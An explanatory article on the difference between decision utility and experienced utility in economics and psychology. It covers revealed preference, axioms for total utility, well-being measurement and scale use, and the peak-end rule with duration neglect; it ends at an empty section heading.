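# Decision Utility and Experienced Utility: What People Choose, What They Enjoy, and Which Counts as Welfare

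## What are decision utility and experienced utility?

Decision utility and experienced utility are two meanings of "utility" in economics and the psychology of choice. The decision utility of an outcome is the weight it has in a person's decisions, which observers infer from the person's choices. Its experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure the person feels while living through it. The two probably match much of the time, since people tend to go back to the food and company they enjoy. When they differ, anyone judging welfare, meaning how well a person's life or situation goes for that person, has to decide which one to use.

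*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), the standard reference for the distinction, describes a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and quickly pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two toasters. An observer who recorded only his choices would conclude that the toasters have equal utility for him, even though his reactions leave little doubt that the shock hurts.

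The case is deliberately extreme, but Kahneman and colleagues hold that people with normal memories also make choices that fail to maximise their experienced utility. The history of the word "utility" explains why economists had little use for the second observer for most of the twentieth century.

### From pleasure to choice

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind and held that they determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. He defined utility as an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. In a later note, he complained that the word "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had kept some readers from accepting his principle.

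Bentham and his followers did not try to measure happiness, because they thought its existence was plain from introspection and that choice followed from it automatically. As a result, the economist Daniel McFadden writes in *The New Science of Pleasure* (2013), the pursuit of happiness in this period "explained everything, and predicted nothing".

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the British economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine", the hedonimeter, that would trace the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The area under the curve would give their total happiness over a period. According to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, Edgeworth believed that utility was directly measurable and that advances in "physio-psychology" would make the measurement possible. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes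 the machine as part of a larger plan to make utilitarianism an exact science. Edgeworth modelled each individual as a "quasi-Fechnerian" function, after Gustav Fechner, who helped found psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli.

Economists already had a way to infer utility without such a machine. In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit had reasoned that a person's demand for a good shows how much each further unit adds to their utility, provided that money keeps the same value for them throughout. McFadden describes this as solving an inverse problem, working back from what people buy to the utility that would explain it. Later economists took up the method and gradually dropped the link between utility and pleasure. Irving Fisher argued in 1892 that it made no difference to economics whether desire came from pleasure or sometimes from "duty" or "fear".

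The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto went further and replaced the quantity of pleasure with a scale of preferences. On the older view, one basket of goods might give someone 20 units of utility and another 25, and the difference of 5 was supposed to measure how much more pleasure the second basket gave. On Pareto's view, only the order matters. If the numbers were 2 and 900 instead, the theory would make the same prediction about which basket the person will take. In 1938 Paul Samuelson found that even this version carried "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he tried to rebuild consumer theory on observed behaviour alone.

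Scholars disagree about why the economists wanted to exclude psychology. The usual account is that they wanted a more scientific foundation than private feelings could supply. Hands (2007) sets out this account in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* and partly challenges it. He points out that John Stuart Mill was a firm empiricist and still accepted introspection as evidence. In his reading, the idea of what counts as an observation had changed by the early twentieth century. He also doubts that economists ever objected to psychology as such, rather than to the kind that psychologists were then offering. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, stress a different worry, about comparisons between people. One mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and nothing in either person's conduct would show it.

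Kahneman and colleagues write that by the 1990s the case for leaving experience out rested on two arguments. The first was that nobody can observe or measure feelings. The second was that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose the options that provide them, so their choices contain all the necessary information. But if feelings can't be measured, nobody can check whether people's choices make the most of them, and the second argument has to be taken on trust. Kahneman and colleagues complain that economists took it on trust, using the proposition that people maximise utility to interpret other facts without ever testing it. They answer the first argument by citing psychophysics, where researchers routinely measure sensations as private as the loudness of a noise. Their opening reply to the second is the example of the man with the toasters.

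### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

Samuelson's approach became known as revealed preference. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) defines it as inferring preferences from observed choices, whereas older theory took preferences or utility as given.

Suppose a café sells tea and coffee, and a customer who can afford either takes tea. An economist records that she strictly prefers tea to coffee. The next day, with both still on sale and affordable, she takes coffee. By the same rule, the economist now records that she strictly prefers coffee to tea, which contradicts the first record. To rule out such contradictions, the method needs a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that a person who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y but not X from any set of options containing both.

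Real purchases rarely come with a list of the alternatives, so these have to be inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2022) explains that economists use prices and a person's purchases to work out what else the same money would have bought, and treat all of it as available and passed over. Because researchers can't observe a person choosing from every possible menu, they often also need a stronger condition that covers chains of choices. If someone chooses X over Y, and elsewhere Y over Z, they must never choose Z over X.

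The café customer may have wanted a change, and few people would call her irrational, but an economist can no longer say which drink she prefers. In *The road not taken*, Bruni and Sugden (2007) identify this as a problem that Pareto's programme never got rid of, because an economics separate from psychology still has to justify its assumption that preferences are consistent and stable.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a person chooses what is better for him. The man with the toasters can satisfy the weak axiom and still choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that distinguishes people who are indifferent between two options from people who cannot compare them, which is to add a small bonus to one option and see whether it tips the choice. If someone taped a coin to the faulty toaster each morning, the man would presumably use that toaster every day.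 His choices would then reveal a stable, consistent preference for the toaster that hurts him.

### Five kinds of utility on one holiday

A shock is over in an instant, but most outcomes that people care about last for hours or weeks, and a person can assess them before, during and after. Kahneman and colleagues therefore needed more than two terms. One of their examples is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The table describes such a trip by an imaginary traveller, Ruth.

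| Kind of utility | Definition | Ruth's safari |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility | A person's belief about how much they will enjoy a future outcome | In January she pictures lions on an open plain and expects to love nearly every day |
| Decision utility | The weight of an outcome in a person's decisions, inferred from choices | She books the safari and turns down a cheaper week at the beach |
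| Instant utility | How good or bad one moment feels, reported or recorded at that moment | She is hot and bored three hours into a drive, then thrilled when a leopard crosses the road |
| Total utility | The value of a whole episode, computed from its moments by stated rules | An analyst with a record of all those moments, including the evenings when she shows her pictures to friends, works out one figure |
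| Remembered utility | A person's later overall evaluation of a past episode | In October she calls it the best holiday of her life |

Total utility is the only one of these that Ruth neither feels nor reports. Someone has to calculate it, and the result depends on a rule about how moments count and on where the episode ends. If it ends at the airport, the total excludes the slide shows and whatever pleasure they gave. Remembered utility is easier to obtain, since one can ask her, and Kahneman and colleagues class it as a second way of reporting experienced utility. But she judges from memory, and her judgement can be wrong about the moments it is supposed to sum up.

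If the long drives filled most of Ruth's waking hours, she might have had more total enjoyment at the beach. She would still have expected to enjoy the safari more, booked it and remembered it as better. She might well book it again, and neither her travel agent nor a customer satisfaction survey would detect a problem.

### The inference from choice to welfare

Revealed preference began as a way to explain and predict what people buy, and for that purpose Fisher was right that the motive hardly matters. Economists also use it to judge whether people are better off. McFadden describes the traditional view as one on which market choices provide all the measurements needed both to reveal consumers' preferences and to assess their well-being, and he notes that this theory underlies most economic policy. The second use needs a longer argument:

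1. People choose what they prefer.
2. People prefer what will be good for them.
3. So people's choices measure their welfare.

Inconsistent choices and false beliefs both threaten the first premise. If a person chooses tea over coffee from one menu and coffee over tea from another, there may be no single preference for the choices to express. False beliefs are a problem because, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains, economists regard a choice as the joint result of a person's constraints, beliefs and preferences, so nobody can infer the preferences from the choice without knowing the beliefs. The man with the toasters surely prefers not to get a shock, but he doesn't know that the left-hand toaster will give him one. An economist could therefore say that nothing is wrong with his preferences and only his choices are misleading. This defence is reasonable, but it gives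 up the claim that choices contain all the necessary information, since someone now has to know what the man does not.

The second premise depends on foresight. To prefer what will be good for her, Ruth has to predict how three hours in a hot vehicle will feel, and she can be wrong about that even if she has all the facts about the route. If she has been on safari before, her prediction will draw on her memory of it. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can learn from experience to maximise only the utility they remember, and they report experiments in which many people chose to repeat the longer of two painful episodes because it had ended more mildly. An error in memory can therefore lead to a wrong prediction and then a bad choice, even if the person is perfectly consistent.

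People also act from motives other than their own happiness, and these cases are harder to classify. For example, a woman gives up a pleasant job to nurse her dying father. She expects a miserable year and has one, and afterwards she remembers it accurately and says she would do it again. She has made no mistake of prediction or memory, and her choices are consistent, yet they are a poor guide to her pleasure. Whether they are also a poor guide to her welfare depends on whether welfare consists in pleasure, which measuring her feelings cannot settle.

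Kahneman and colleagues accept the point and limit their claims accordingly. Despite their title, they do not endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as sovereign masters. They write that their analysis applies where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion" for evaluating outcomes. They add that such situations certainly exist but do not cover all of human life.

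How many there are is open to argument. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes two conditions that the separate value judgement would have to establish. The first, comprehensiveness, is that the measurement captures everything relevant in the person's experience at each moment. A pain scale that leaves out a patient's fear fails this condition. The second, personal independence, is that the episode adds the same amount to a life whatever else that life contains. A holiday that changes how someone thinks about their job fails this one. Read provisionally concludes that few episodes shorter than a whole life would meet both conditions. That seems too strict for the simplest comparisons. We can say that the man would do better with the right-hand toaster without a full account of what an electric shock does to a life. It is enough that the two toasters make the same toast and that nothing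 he cares about gives him a reason to choose the shock. Ruth's safari and the woman's year with her father are much further from fitting that description.

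## How can experienced utility be measured and added up over time?

An observer can rank the two toasters without measuring anything, because only one of them makes the man gasp. To rank Ruth's safari against a week at the beach, the observer would need a record of how she felt throughout each holiday and a rule for turning each record into a single number.

### Recording feelings

The nearest thing to Edgeworth's hedonimeter is a lever or sliding knob that a person keeps adjusting during an experience. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) describes an experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14°C and reported their pain on a scale from 0 to 14. The average rose from 4.0 after ten seconds to 8.4 after a minute, then fell to about 6.5 over the next half minute while the experimenters warmed the water by one degree. Giving such reports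 does not seem to disturb the experience much, since Kahneman and colleagues note that in several studies it had little or no effect on how people judged the episode afterwards. The method tracks feelings from moment to moment, but people can't keep adjusting a lever through an ordinary working day, so researchers have mostly used it for short episodes such as film clips and loud noises.

Psychologists developed experience sampling to measure how people feel in daily life. Participants carry a handheld computer that prompts them several times a day to record where they are, what they are doing, who is with them and how strongly they feel emotions and states such as anger, happiness and tiredness. They report on the present moment, which leaves little room for memory to distort their answers. However, the method is expensive, burdens participants and rarely captures uncommon or brief events.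 If Ruth sees a leopard for two minutes during a week, six prompts a day will almost certainly miss it.

*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman et al., 2004) introduced a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method. Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and write a short diary of them. They then note what they were doing in each episode and with whom, and rate twelve feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). The diary comes first because remembering what happened should help people remember how it felt. In the main sample, 909 women in Texas who had worked the day before listed about 14 episodes each, lasting an hour on average. The method covers the whole day, but respondents rate each episode only once, so Ruth's ratings of the drive would have to combine her boredom with her feelings about the leopard.

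The women rated their positive feelings at 4.59 on average while socialising, 3.62 while working and 3.45 while commuting. Taking care of their children scored 3.86, not far above housework. In earlier surveys that asked in general terms which activities people enjoyed, time with their children came top. Kahneman suggests that people answer a general question by stating a belief ("I enjoy my kids"), but describe what they experienced when asked about a particular evening. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers categorised episodes. When they grouped episodes by company instead of activity, those with children scored 4.04, only slightly below those with a husband or partner.

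To test the method, the researchers compared its results with those from experience sampling. Both showed tiredness falling until about noon and then rising. People are unlikely to have made up this pattern, since most would expect tiredness to climb steadily through the day. But the two sets of data came from different people, so only the averages could be compared, and it remains unclear whether one person would give the same answers by both methods. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries* that it was still unclear whether researchers could use the methods interchangeably to track how a person's emotions fluctuate, and they set out to compare them in 90 people aged 50 or older.

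Economists more often use a simpler self-reported measure of well-being, the answer to a question such as "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" This is a judgement about a life rather than a report of a moment, and people largely construct it on the spot. In one experiment that Kahneman and Krueger recount, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz left a dime on a photocopier for half of his participants to find, and those who found it reported substantially higher satisfaction with their lives. Among the women in Texas, life satisfaction correlated at only 0.38 with the balance of good and bad feelings over the day. Life satisfaction is therefore a poor stand-in for instant utility, although much of the evidence on how people use rating scales comes from such questions.

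### From moments to a total

Kahneman and colleagues draw a perfect record of an episode as a profile, a curve that shows the level of instant utility at each moment, with zero for a moment that feels neither good nor bad. They believe that people can identify this zero reliably, and compare it to the neutral point in the sense of temperature. Someone who keeps each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually reports that both hands feel neither hot nor cold, so different conditions can produce the same neutral feeling.

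They then propose three axioms for ranking profiles by total utility:

1. Adding a neutral period to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total of the whole.

Their Theorem 1 is that, given a technical condition of continuity, these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

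∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and the integral runs over the length of the episode. The function v converts each reported level into the amount that a moment at that level contributes. It is nondecreasing, so a better moment never contributes less than a worse one, and v(0) = 0, so neutral moments contribute nothing.

The proof starts by dividing the time into equal slices. The third axiom implies that the ranking of two versions of one part does not depend on what comes before or after it, so the value of a profile is the sum of the values of its slices. The first axiom implies that a slice of pleasure surrounded by neutral time is worth the same wherever it falls, so a single function v applies to every slice. The sum becomes an integral as the slices get thinner.

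Suppose that Ruth rates four hours of a safari drive and four hours at the beach on a scale from −10 to +10.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total if v(u) = u | Total if v squares u and keeps its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari drive | −1 | −1 | −1 | +8 | 5 | 61 |
| Beach | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 8 | 16 |

The beach has the higher total utility under the first v, and the safari does under the second. Both versions satisfy all three axioms. The theorem assumes only that Ruth's numbers rank her moments correctly and mark the neutral point correctly, which isn't enough to determine whether one hour at +8 makes up for three hours of boredom. Some comparisons come out the same for every v. If another day at the beach had gone +2, +2, +2, +9, it would be at least as good as the safari, because each of its hours, ranked from worst to best, is better than the corresponding hour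 of the safari. Since the boredom lasted three hours and the leopard one, the safari is good on balance only if the hour with the leopard contributes more than three times as much as each boring hour takes away.

A fourth axiom settles the remaining cases by requiring that two profiles keep their ranking when each receives the same increase in instant utility for the same length of time, whatever levels the increases start from. Moving an hour from +7 to +8 must then add the same amount to total utility as moving one from +1 to +2. Suppose two identical profiles have level x in the first half and zero in the second. Raising the second half of one by e and the first half of the other by e must leave them equal, so v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e). A nondecreasing function that satisfies this for all values is a straight line through zero. Total utility is then the integral of instant utility, which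 is Edgeworth's area under the curve, and the beach wins by 8 to 5. The third axiom now follows from the others and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

### Order, delay and separability

Both of the safari's totals would be the same if the leopard had appeared in the first hour instead of the fourth, because under the theorem only the time spent at each level of instant utility counts. By contrast, people remembering an episode give heavy weight to its last moments, and in standard economics a person may rationally discount the future, giving a pleasure less weight the later it comes.

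Kahneman and colleagues exclude discounting by assumption rather than proving it mistaken. They measure profiles in "stopwatch time", with the clock at zero when each episode begins. Their first axiom also excludes discounting, because under it a neutral hour added before a pleasure delays the pleasure without reducing its value. They argue that discounting belongs to someone making a decision, who gives the present more weight than next year, whereas total utility describes a whole episode and doesn't depend on the date of the evaluation. They add that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. Leaving out discounting seems right for adding up what a person felt. But economists who defend discounting can accept the sum and still deny that it determines what anyone should choose, since whether a person ought to care equally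 about all of those feelings is a separate question.

The third axiom, separability, allows each hour's utility to be added without regard to the other hours. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this is unreasonable for outcomes such as walks and books. In their example, whether someone would do better to spend the afternoon on a strenuous walk or with a book depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They keep the axiom for instant utility. If tennis has left someone exhausted, they will enjoy the walk less and give it lower ratings as they go. On this view, the afternoon's ratings already include every effect of the morning on the afternoon's enjoyment.

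This reply protects the axiom from the usual counterexamples, but only if the single number for each moment includes everything relevant to how good that moment is, including dread, relief and the pleasure of looking forward. This is the condition of comprehensiveness from the previous section, and it is hard to meet. The reply also doesn't answer the objection that a bad year followed by a good one is better than the same two years in reverse, even if the feelings are exactly the same. Someone who thinks this is judging something besides experience, which the theorem doesn't cover.

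Personal independence, the other condition from that section, fails if the safari leads Ruth to change her job. An analyst can lengthen the record to include the later effects, but must then compare two possible lives, and Ruth will live and report on only one of them. Edgeworth wanted the integral to run from the present into the infinite future, but he relied on an imaginary machine to take the measurements.

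### From a report to a state of mind

Everything so far assumes that Ruth's numbers track her feelings. The economist Douglas Bernheim doubts that anyone can establish this. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, separates a person's internal well-being, u, from the happiness the person reports, h, and writes the relation between them as

h = R(u, s, E).

Here s stands for the person's sensations, such as hunger or shame, and E for the environment, meaning their circumstances and the processes that shape their experience. Researchers can observe E and h, and perhaps part of s. They want to know u but don't know the reporting function R. Since the environment may affect both how people feel and how they answer, the same reports fit many accounts of who is better off.

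Bernheim imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a man unless he says he is extremely happy. The man then reports greater happiness even though he is worse off. Bernheim points out that a coerced report is unacceptable because it misstates how the person feels, so a rule of accepting only freely given reports already treats the feeling, not the report, as what matters. He also regards coercion as the extreme end of ordinary influence. If a policy cut everyone's income by five per cent and also encouraged a social norm against complaining, reported happiness might hold steady or improve, and no clear line separates this pressure from the gunman's.

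A scale from one to seven has no units, so people have to decide for themselves what each number means. If they use the midpoint for their usual state, their average report will always be near the midpoint, however good or bad that state is. Bernheim applies this to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that reported happiness in some countries has not risen with income over the decades. If people reset the scale as their lives improve, flat reports are compatible with any relation between income and well-being. The same explanation could apply when people's reported happiness jumps after a change in circumstances and then drifts back. They may have got used to their new lives, or they may only have changed how they use the scale.

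Momentary reports reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kahneman and Krueger cite an experience sampling study that found no significant difference in average mood between patients on kidney dialysis and a matched comparison group. They take it as evidence that people adapt emotionally to serious illness. It could also mean that the patients had lowered their standard for a good moment. Bernheim adds that brain scans would not necessarily show which reading is right, because the brain's response to a pleasure might itself shift with what a person expects.

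Bernheim also argues that a state of mind has many aspects, which the brain may not combine into one overall level of happiness. If it doesn't, researchers have to choose a formula for combining them. Studies using the day reconstruction method typically compute "net affect", the average of three positive feelings minus the average of six negative ones. A formula that gave more weight to depression than to frustration could rank some days differently. Bernheim also calls adding up reports over time arbitrary in the absence of objective principles. The 1997 axioms resolve this second problem for anyone who accepts them, because they imply that moments should be added up with an integral, but they don't help with combining warmth, anger and worry within one moment.

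### What validation studies can establish

Defenders of self-reports answer mainly with evidence that the reports predict health and physiological measurements, and Kahneman and Krueger collect several examples. In one study, researchers exposed volunteers to a cold virus, and those who had reported higher life satisfaction were less likely to fall ill and recovered sooner if they did. In another, more satisfied people healed faster from a small wound the researchers gave them. A third study asked 228 people to rate their happiness every 20 minutes during a working day and measured their cortisol, a hormone linked to several health risks. The happiest fifth had cortisol levels about 32 per cent lower than the least happy fifth. Reported life satisfaction also correlated at 0.30 with the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, a difference that other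 experiments have linked to pleasant and unpleasant states.

Other people's judgements also agree with self-reports. Kahneman and colleagues describe 53 patients who gave no ratings during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Instead, an observer estimated their discomfort every minute. A summary of these estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' later evaluations.

Bernheim calls the argument from such correlations circular. He says it shows that the measures have something in common, but not that this is well-being. He is right that correlations cannot prove the measures capture well-being. A cheerful temperament, for instance, might raise a person's ratings and protect against colds without making each hour feel better. But the studies are evidence against the more damaging possibility that reports reflect little besides politeness and social norms, since it is hard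 to see why those would make a wound heal faster.

The same difficulty arises with choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that even unlimited data on a perfectly rational person's choices could never reveal which situations make that person better off. They imagine someone who would be happier if others removed a temptation, such as sweets, but who would feel weak and humiliated if he removed it himself. He never chooses to be without sweets, so his behaviour looks like that of someone who is glad to have them. To tell the two apart, an economist needs either a further assumption or another kind of data, such as a measure of happiness. Bernheim agrees that choices do not reveal internal well-being, and proposes defining welfare directly by choice instead.

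If untestable assumptions are unavoidable, comparisons that rely less on them are more trustworthy. When one woman rates her commute and her dinner in the same sitting, she has little opportunity to change how she uses the scale between the two answers. She may still shade her answers towards what is socially acceptable, but that would probably raise her rating of childcare, so the low ratings for childcare are more believable. Comparisons between countries or decades are much less trustworthy, because customs, expectations and the meaning of the numbers may all differ along with people's feelings.

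### Do people use the scale alike?

Even honest and accurate respondents have to fit their feelings into a few categories, so which group appears happier on average can depend on the numbers assigned to those categories. Suppose two towns of ten people each are asked whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". In the first town, four people say "not too happy" and six say "very happy". In the second, all ten say "pretty happy". If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, the first town has the higher average, 2.2 to 2.0. But if the step from "not too" to "pretty" feels three times as large as the step from "pretty" to "very", the answers should count as 1, 2.5 and 3. The second town then has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.2.

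Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects almost every comparison of average happiness between groups. Ranking two groups without assumptions about how happiness is distributed would require, among other things, that nobody in the happier group choose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group choose the highest, which essentially never happens in real surveys. Researchers usually assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve within each group, but then the ranking stays the same under every relabelling of the scale only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

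In an appendix of empirical results, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known findings and reversed all of them. For example, the standard method shows average happiness in the United States falling slightly as national income rises. The spread of happiness also falls, so fewer people are at the miserable end. If differences among unhappy people count for more than differences among happy ones, average happiness rises instead, though the rise is statistically significant only on a much more lopsided scale. Wherever their data allowed a test, Bond and Lang also rejected the assumption that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way. But that test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a particular transformation of one.

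Before this work, many economists had stopped worrying about whether the steps between answers on a satisfaction scale are equal, because a 2004 study found that methods that treat the answers as equally spaced numbers gave much the same results as methods that use only their order. Fabian (2024) explains why this agreement is weak evidence. Methods that use only the order typically assume that underlying satisfaction follows a bell curve, and when the reported answers also form a bell curve, that assumption already implies equal steps.

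How people use the scale is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur score how far a scale departs from equal steps, from 0 for perfectly even spacing to 1 when the entire distance lies between two neighbouring answers. The relabelling of the two towns scores 0.5. In experiments that used several methods to measure how respondents space the answers, they found that many spaced them evenly or nearly so, and that extreme departures were rare.

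They then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the results would change sign under some relabelling that keeps the answers in order, but only about 25 per cent would do so under a relabelling that is plausible given their experiments. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to change sign. These findings are considerably more encouraging than Bond and Lang's account, though a quarter of the results is still a large share.

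The sizes of effects were less robust to relabelling than their signs. The effects of unemployment and higher income, for instance, mostly kept their signs, but the amount of income needed to make up for a spell of unemployment varied substantially even under plausible relabellings. Total utility depends on this kind of trade-off, since Ruth's leopard has to make up for three hours of boredom. The reanalysed papers rely on surveys of well-being, so their figures may not apply to moment-by-moment records, but the fourth axiom requires equal steps in either case.

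People also differ in how they use the scale, which is a separate source of error. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that individual variation in spacing was largely unrelated to people's observable characteristics, which would make it fairly harmless in large samples. But Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some people simplify the scale by using only a few prominent values, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. He estimates that ignoring this habit has led researchers to underestimate how much extra income adds to life satisfaction, and that it helps explain why education seems to add little or nothing once they account for income. Other economists are working on corrections, for example in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023).

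Researchers can also choose statistics that depend less on the numbers. Relabelling the scale does not change which town has the higher median, so the first town stays ahead. But the median is a poor substitute for a total over time, because the median hour of Ruth's drive is a boring one and the leopard does not affect it. Kahneman and Krueger propose the U-index, the share of time a person spends in episodes where the strongest feeling is a negative one. The index can still compare a woman who never rates anything above 4 with one who uses the whole scale up to 6, provided that each applies the same standard to her good and bad feelings. Among the women in Texas, it was 29 per cent for the morning commute and 7 per cent for dinner. For Ruth, it would be zero at the beach and 75 per cent on the drive, and it would still be 75 per cent if the three dull hours had been agony.

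## Do people remember their experiences accurately enough to choose well?

When Ruth decides whether to book another safari, she will rely on her overall memory of the last one, because she has no hourly record of how she felt. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether such memories are reliable. They gave people two painful experiences, one of which contained all the pain of the other plus some more, and asked which they would rather repeat.

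### The cold-water experiment

The 32 participants, all male students, expected to put a hand in cold water three times. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, warmed the water to about 15°C. Most people find that temperature less painful but still unpleasant. Half of the students had the long trial first. After both trials, all the students chose which one to repeat as the third, but the third trial never took place.

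Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial, though none would have if they had wanted to minimise their pain. The students had recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points during the extra half minute, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only five of them chose the long trial. The researchers suspected that giving ratings might draw attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without ratings. This time, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

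The 21 students who felt relief rated their pain at 8.5 on average after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. Suppose, for simplicity, that their pain stayed at 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell steadily.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 seconds | 8.5 × 60 = 510 | 8.5 × 60 = 510 |
| Extra 30 seconds | none | 6.45 × 30 ≈ 194 |
| Summed pain | 510 | 704 |
| Average of the worst moment and the last | (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 |

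The long trial has more pain in total, and no version of the integral from the previous section could rank it above the short trial, because every moment it adds is worse than neutral. But it does better on the last line of the table, which reflects the peak-end rule, the finding that remembered utility is close to the average of the utility at an episode's most intense moment and at its end.

The milder ending is a likelier explanation for preferring the long trial than lower average pain. On the simplified figures above, the long trial does have the lower average, 7.8 against 8.5. But the cold-water ratings in the previous section show that pain builds up, and if it climbed steadily, it averaged about 6 at most over the first minute. The extra half minute, at 6.45, would then have slightly raised the average.

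After choosing, most of the students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. They remembered duration better. Seventeen of the 32 knew that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it was shorter. But their judgements of length had almost nothing to do with their choices, and one student, after comparing the two durations, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

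### Films, sounds and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, studied pleasure as well as discomfort. They showed 32 students short, plotless film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (an amputation). Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long one roughly three times as long, and each student saw only one version. The students moved a sliding knob to show how they felt during each clip and rated it overall afterward.

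The average of peak and end correlated with the overall ratings at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers took this average into account, the correlation between the ratings and the clips' length was 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. They called this duration neglect: the length of an episode has little or no independent effect on how people later evaluate it. Long versions of the unpleasant clips did get worse ratings, but the students had also grown more uncomfortable as those clips went on. Two of the pleasant clips, of waves and of a puppy, got lower average ratings in the long version. The students enjoyed the waves less and less, but their feelings stayed positive to the end, so the extra minute added pleasure even though it lowered the average rating.

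The unpleasant clips are weaker evidence for the "end" part of the rule. The peak alone predicted their ratings slightly better than the combination did, and the two were so closely correlated (0.91) that the experiment could hardly separate them.

In a second study, 96 students ranked the clips for a videotape meant to be as pleasant, or as little unpleasant, as possible. Length is plainly relevant to that task. In the original results, longer unpleasant clips ranked somewhat worse, with a correlation of 0.24 among students who knew about the task in advance and 0.12 among those who had to rely on memory. Kahneman and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write in *Back to Bentham* that length had no effect at all on the rankings.

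*Back to Bentham* also describes an experiment in which people heard two unpleasant sounds, one right after the other, in either order. One was ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and the other was the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. People tended to prefer hearing the longer one again, and this preference persisted over ten decisions. The memories were only seconds old, so ordinary forgetting probably doesn't explain the preference.

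In the colonoscopy study, patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during the examination and later evaluated the examination as a whole. The procedure took anywhere from 4 to 69 minutes. The patients' overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of peak and end discomfort, but at only 0.03 with duration. Their doctors' judgments of whether they should have used more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the patient had been in discomfort.

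### One moment for the whole episode

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain these results by comparing memory to a set of photographs rather than a film. Someone replaying a film could add up the good and bad parts, but a few photographs show how intense the moments were without recording how long anything lasted. According to *Back to Bentham*, people construct a representative moment in which the peak and the end are prominent, and they judge the whole episode by the feeling it evokes.

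This explains how the students could know which trial was longer and still leave duration out of their comparison. It also predicts that people will choose better when something draws their attention to duration, and they do. In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman gave people lists of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly made every five minutes. People judging one list at a time rated 2-5-8-4 as less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it is the same list with five more minutes of discomfort. But when Kahneman and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, almost everyone chose the short one.

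When the two profiles are seen side by side, they are identical for the first minute, so the only question is whether to add half a minute of pain. Someone choosing from memory instead compares two unpleasant memories and picks the one he dislikes less. The researchers doubted that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have left his hand in the water. For the same reason, *Back to Bentham* suggests that surveys could estimate total utility better by asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

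### A longer procedure with a milder end

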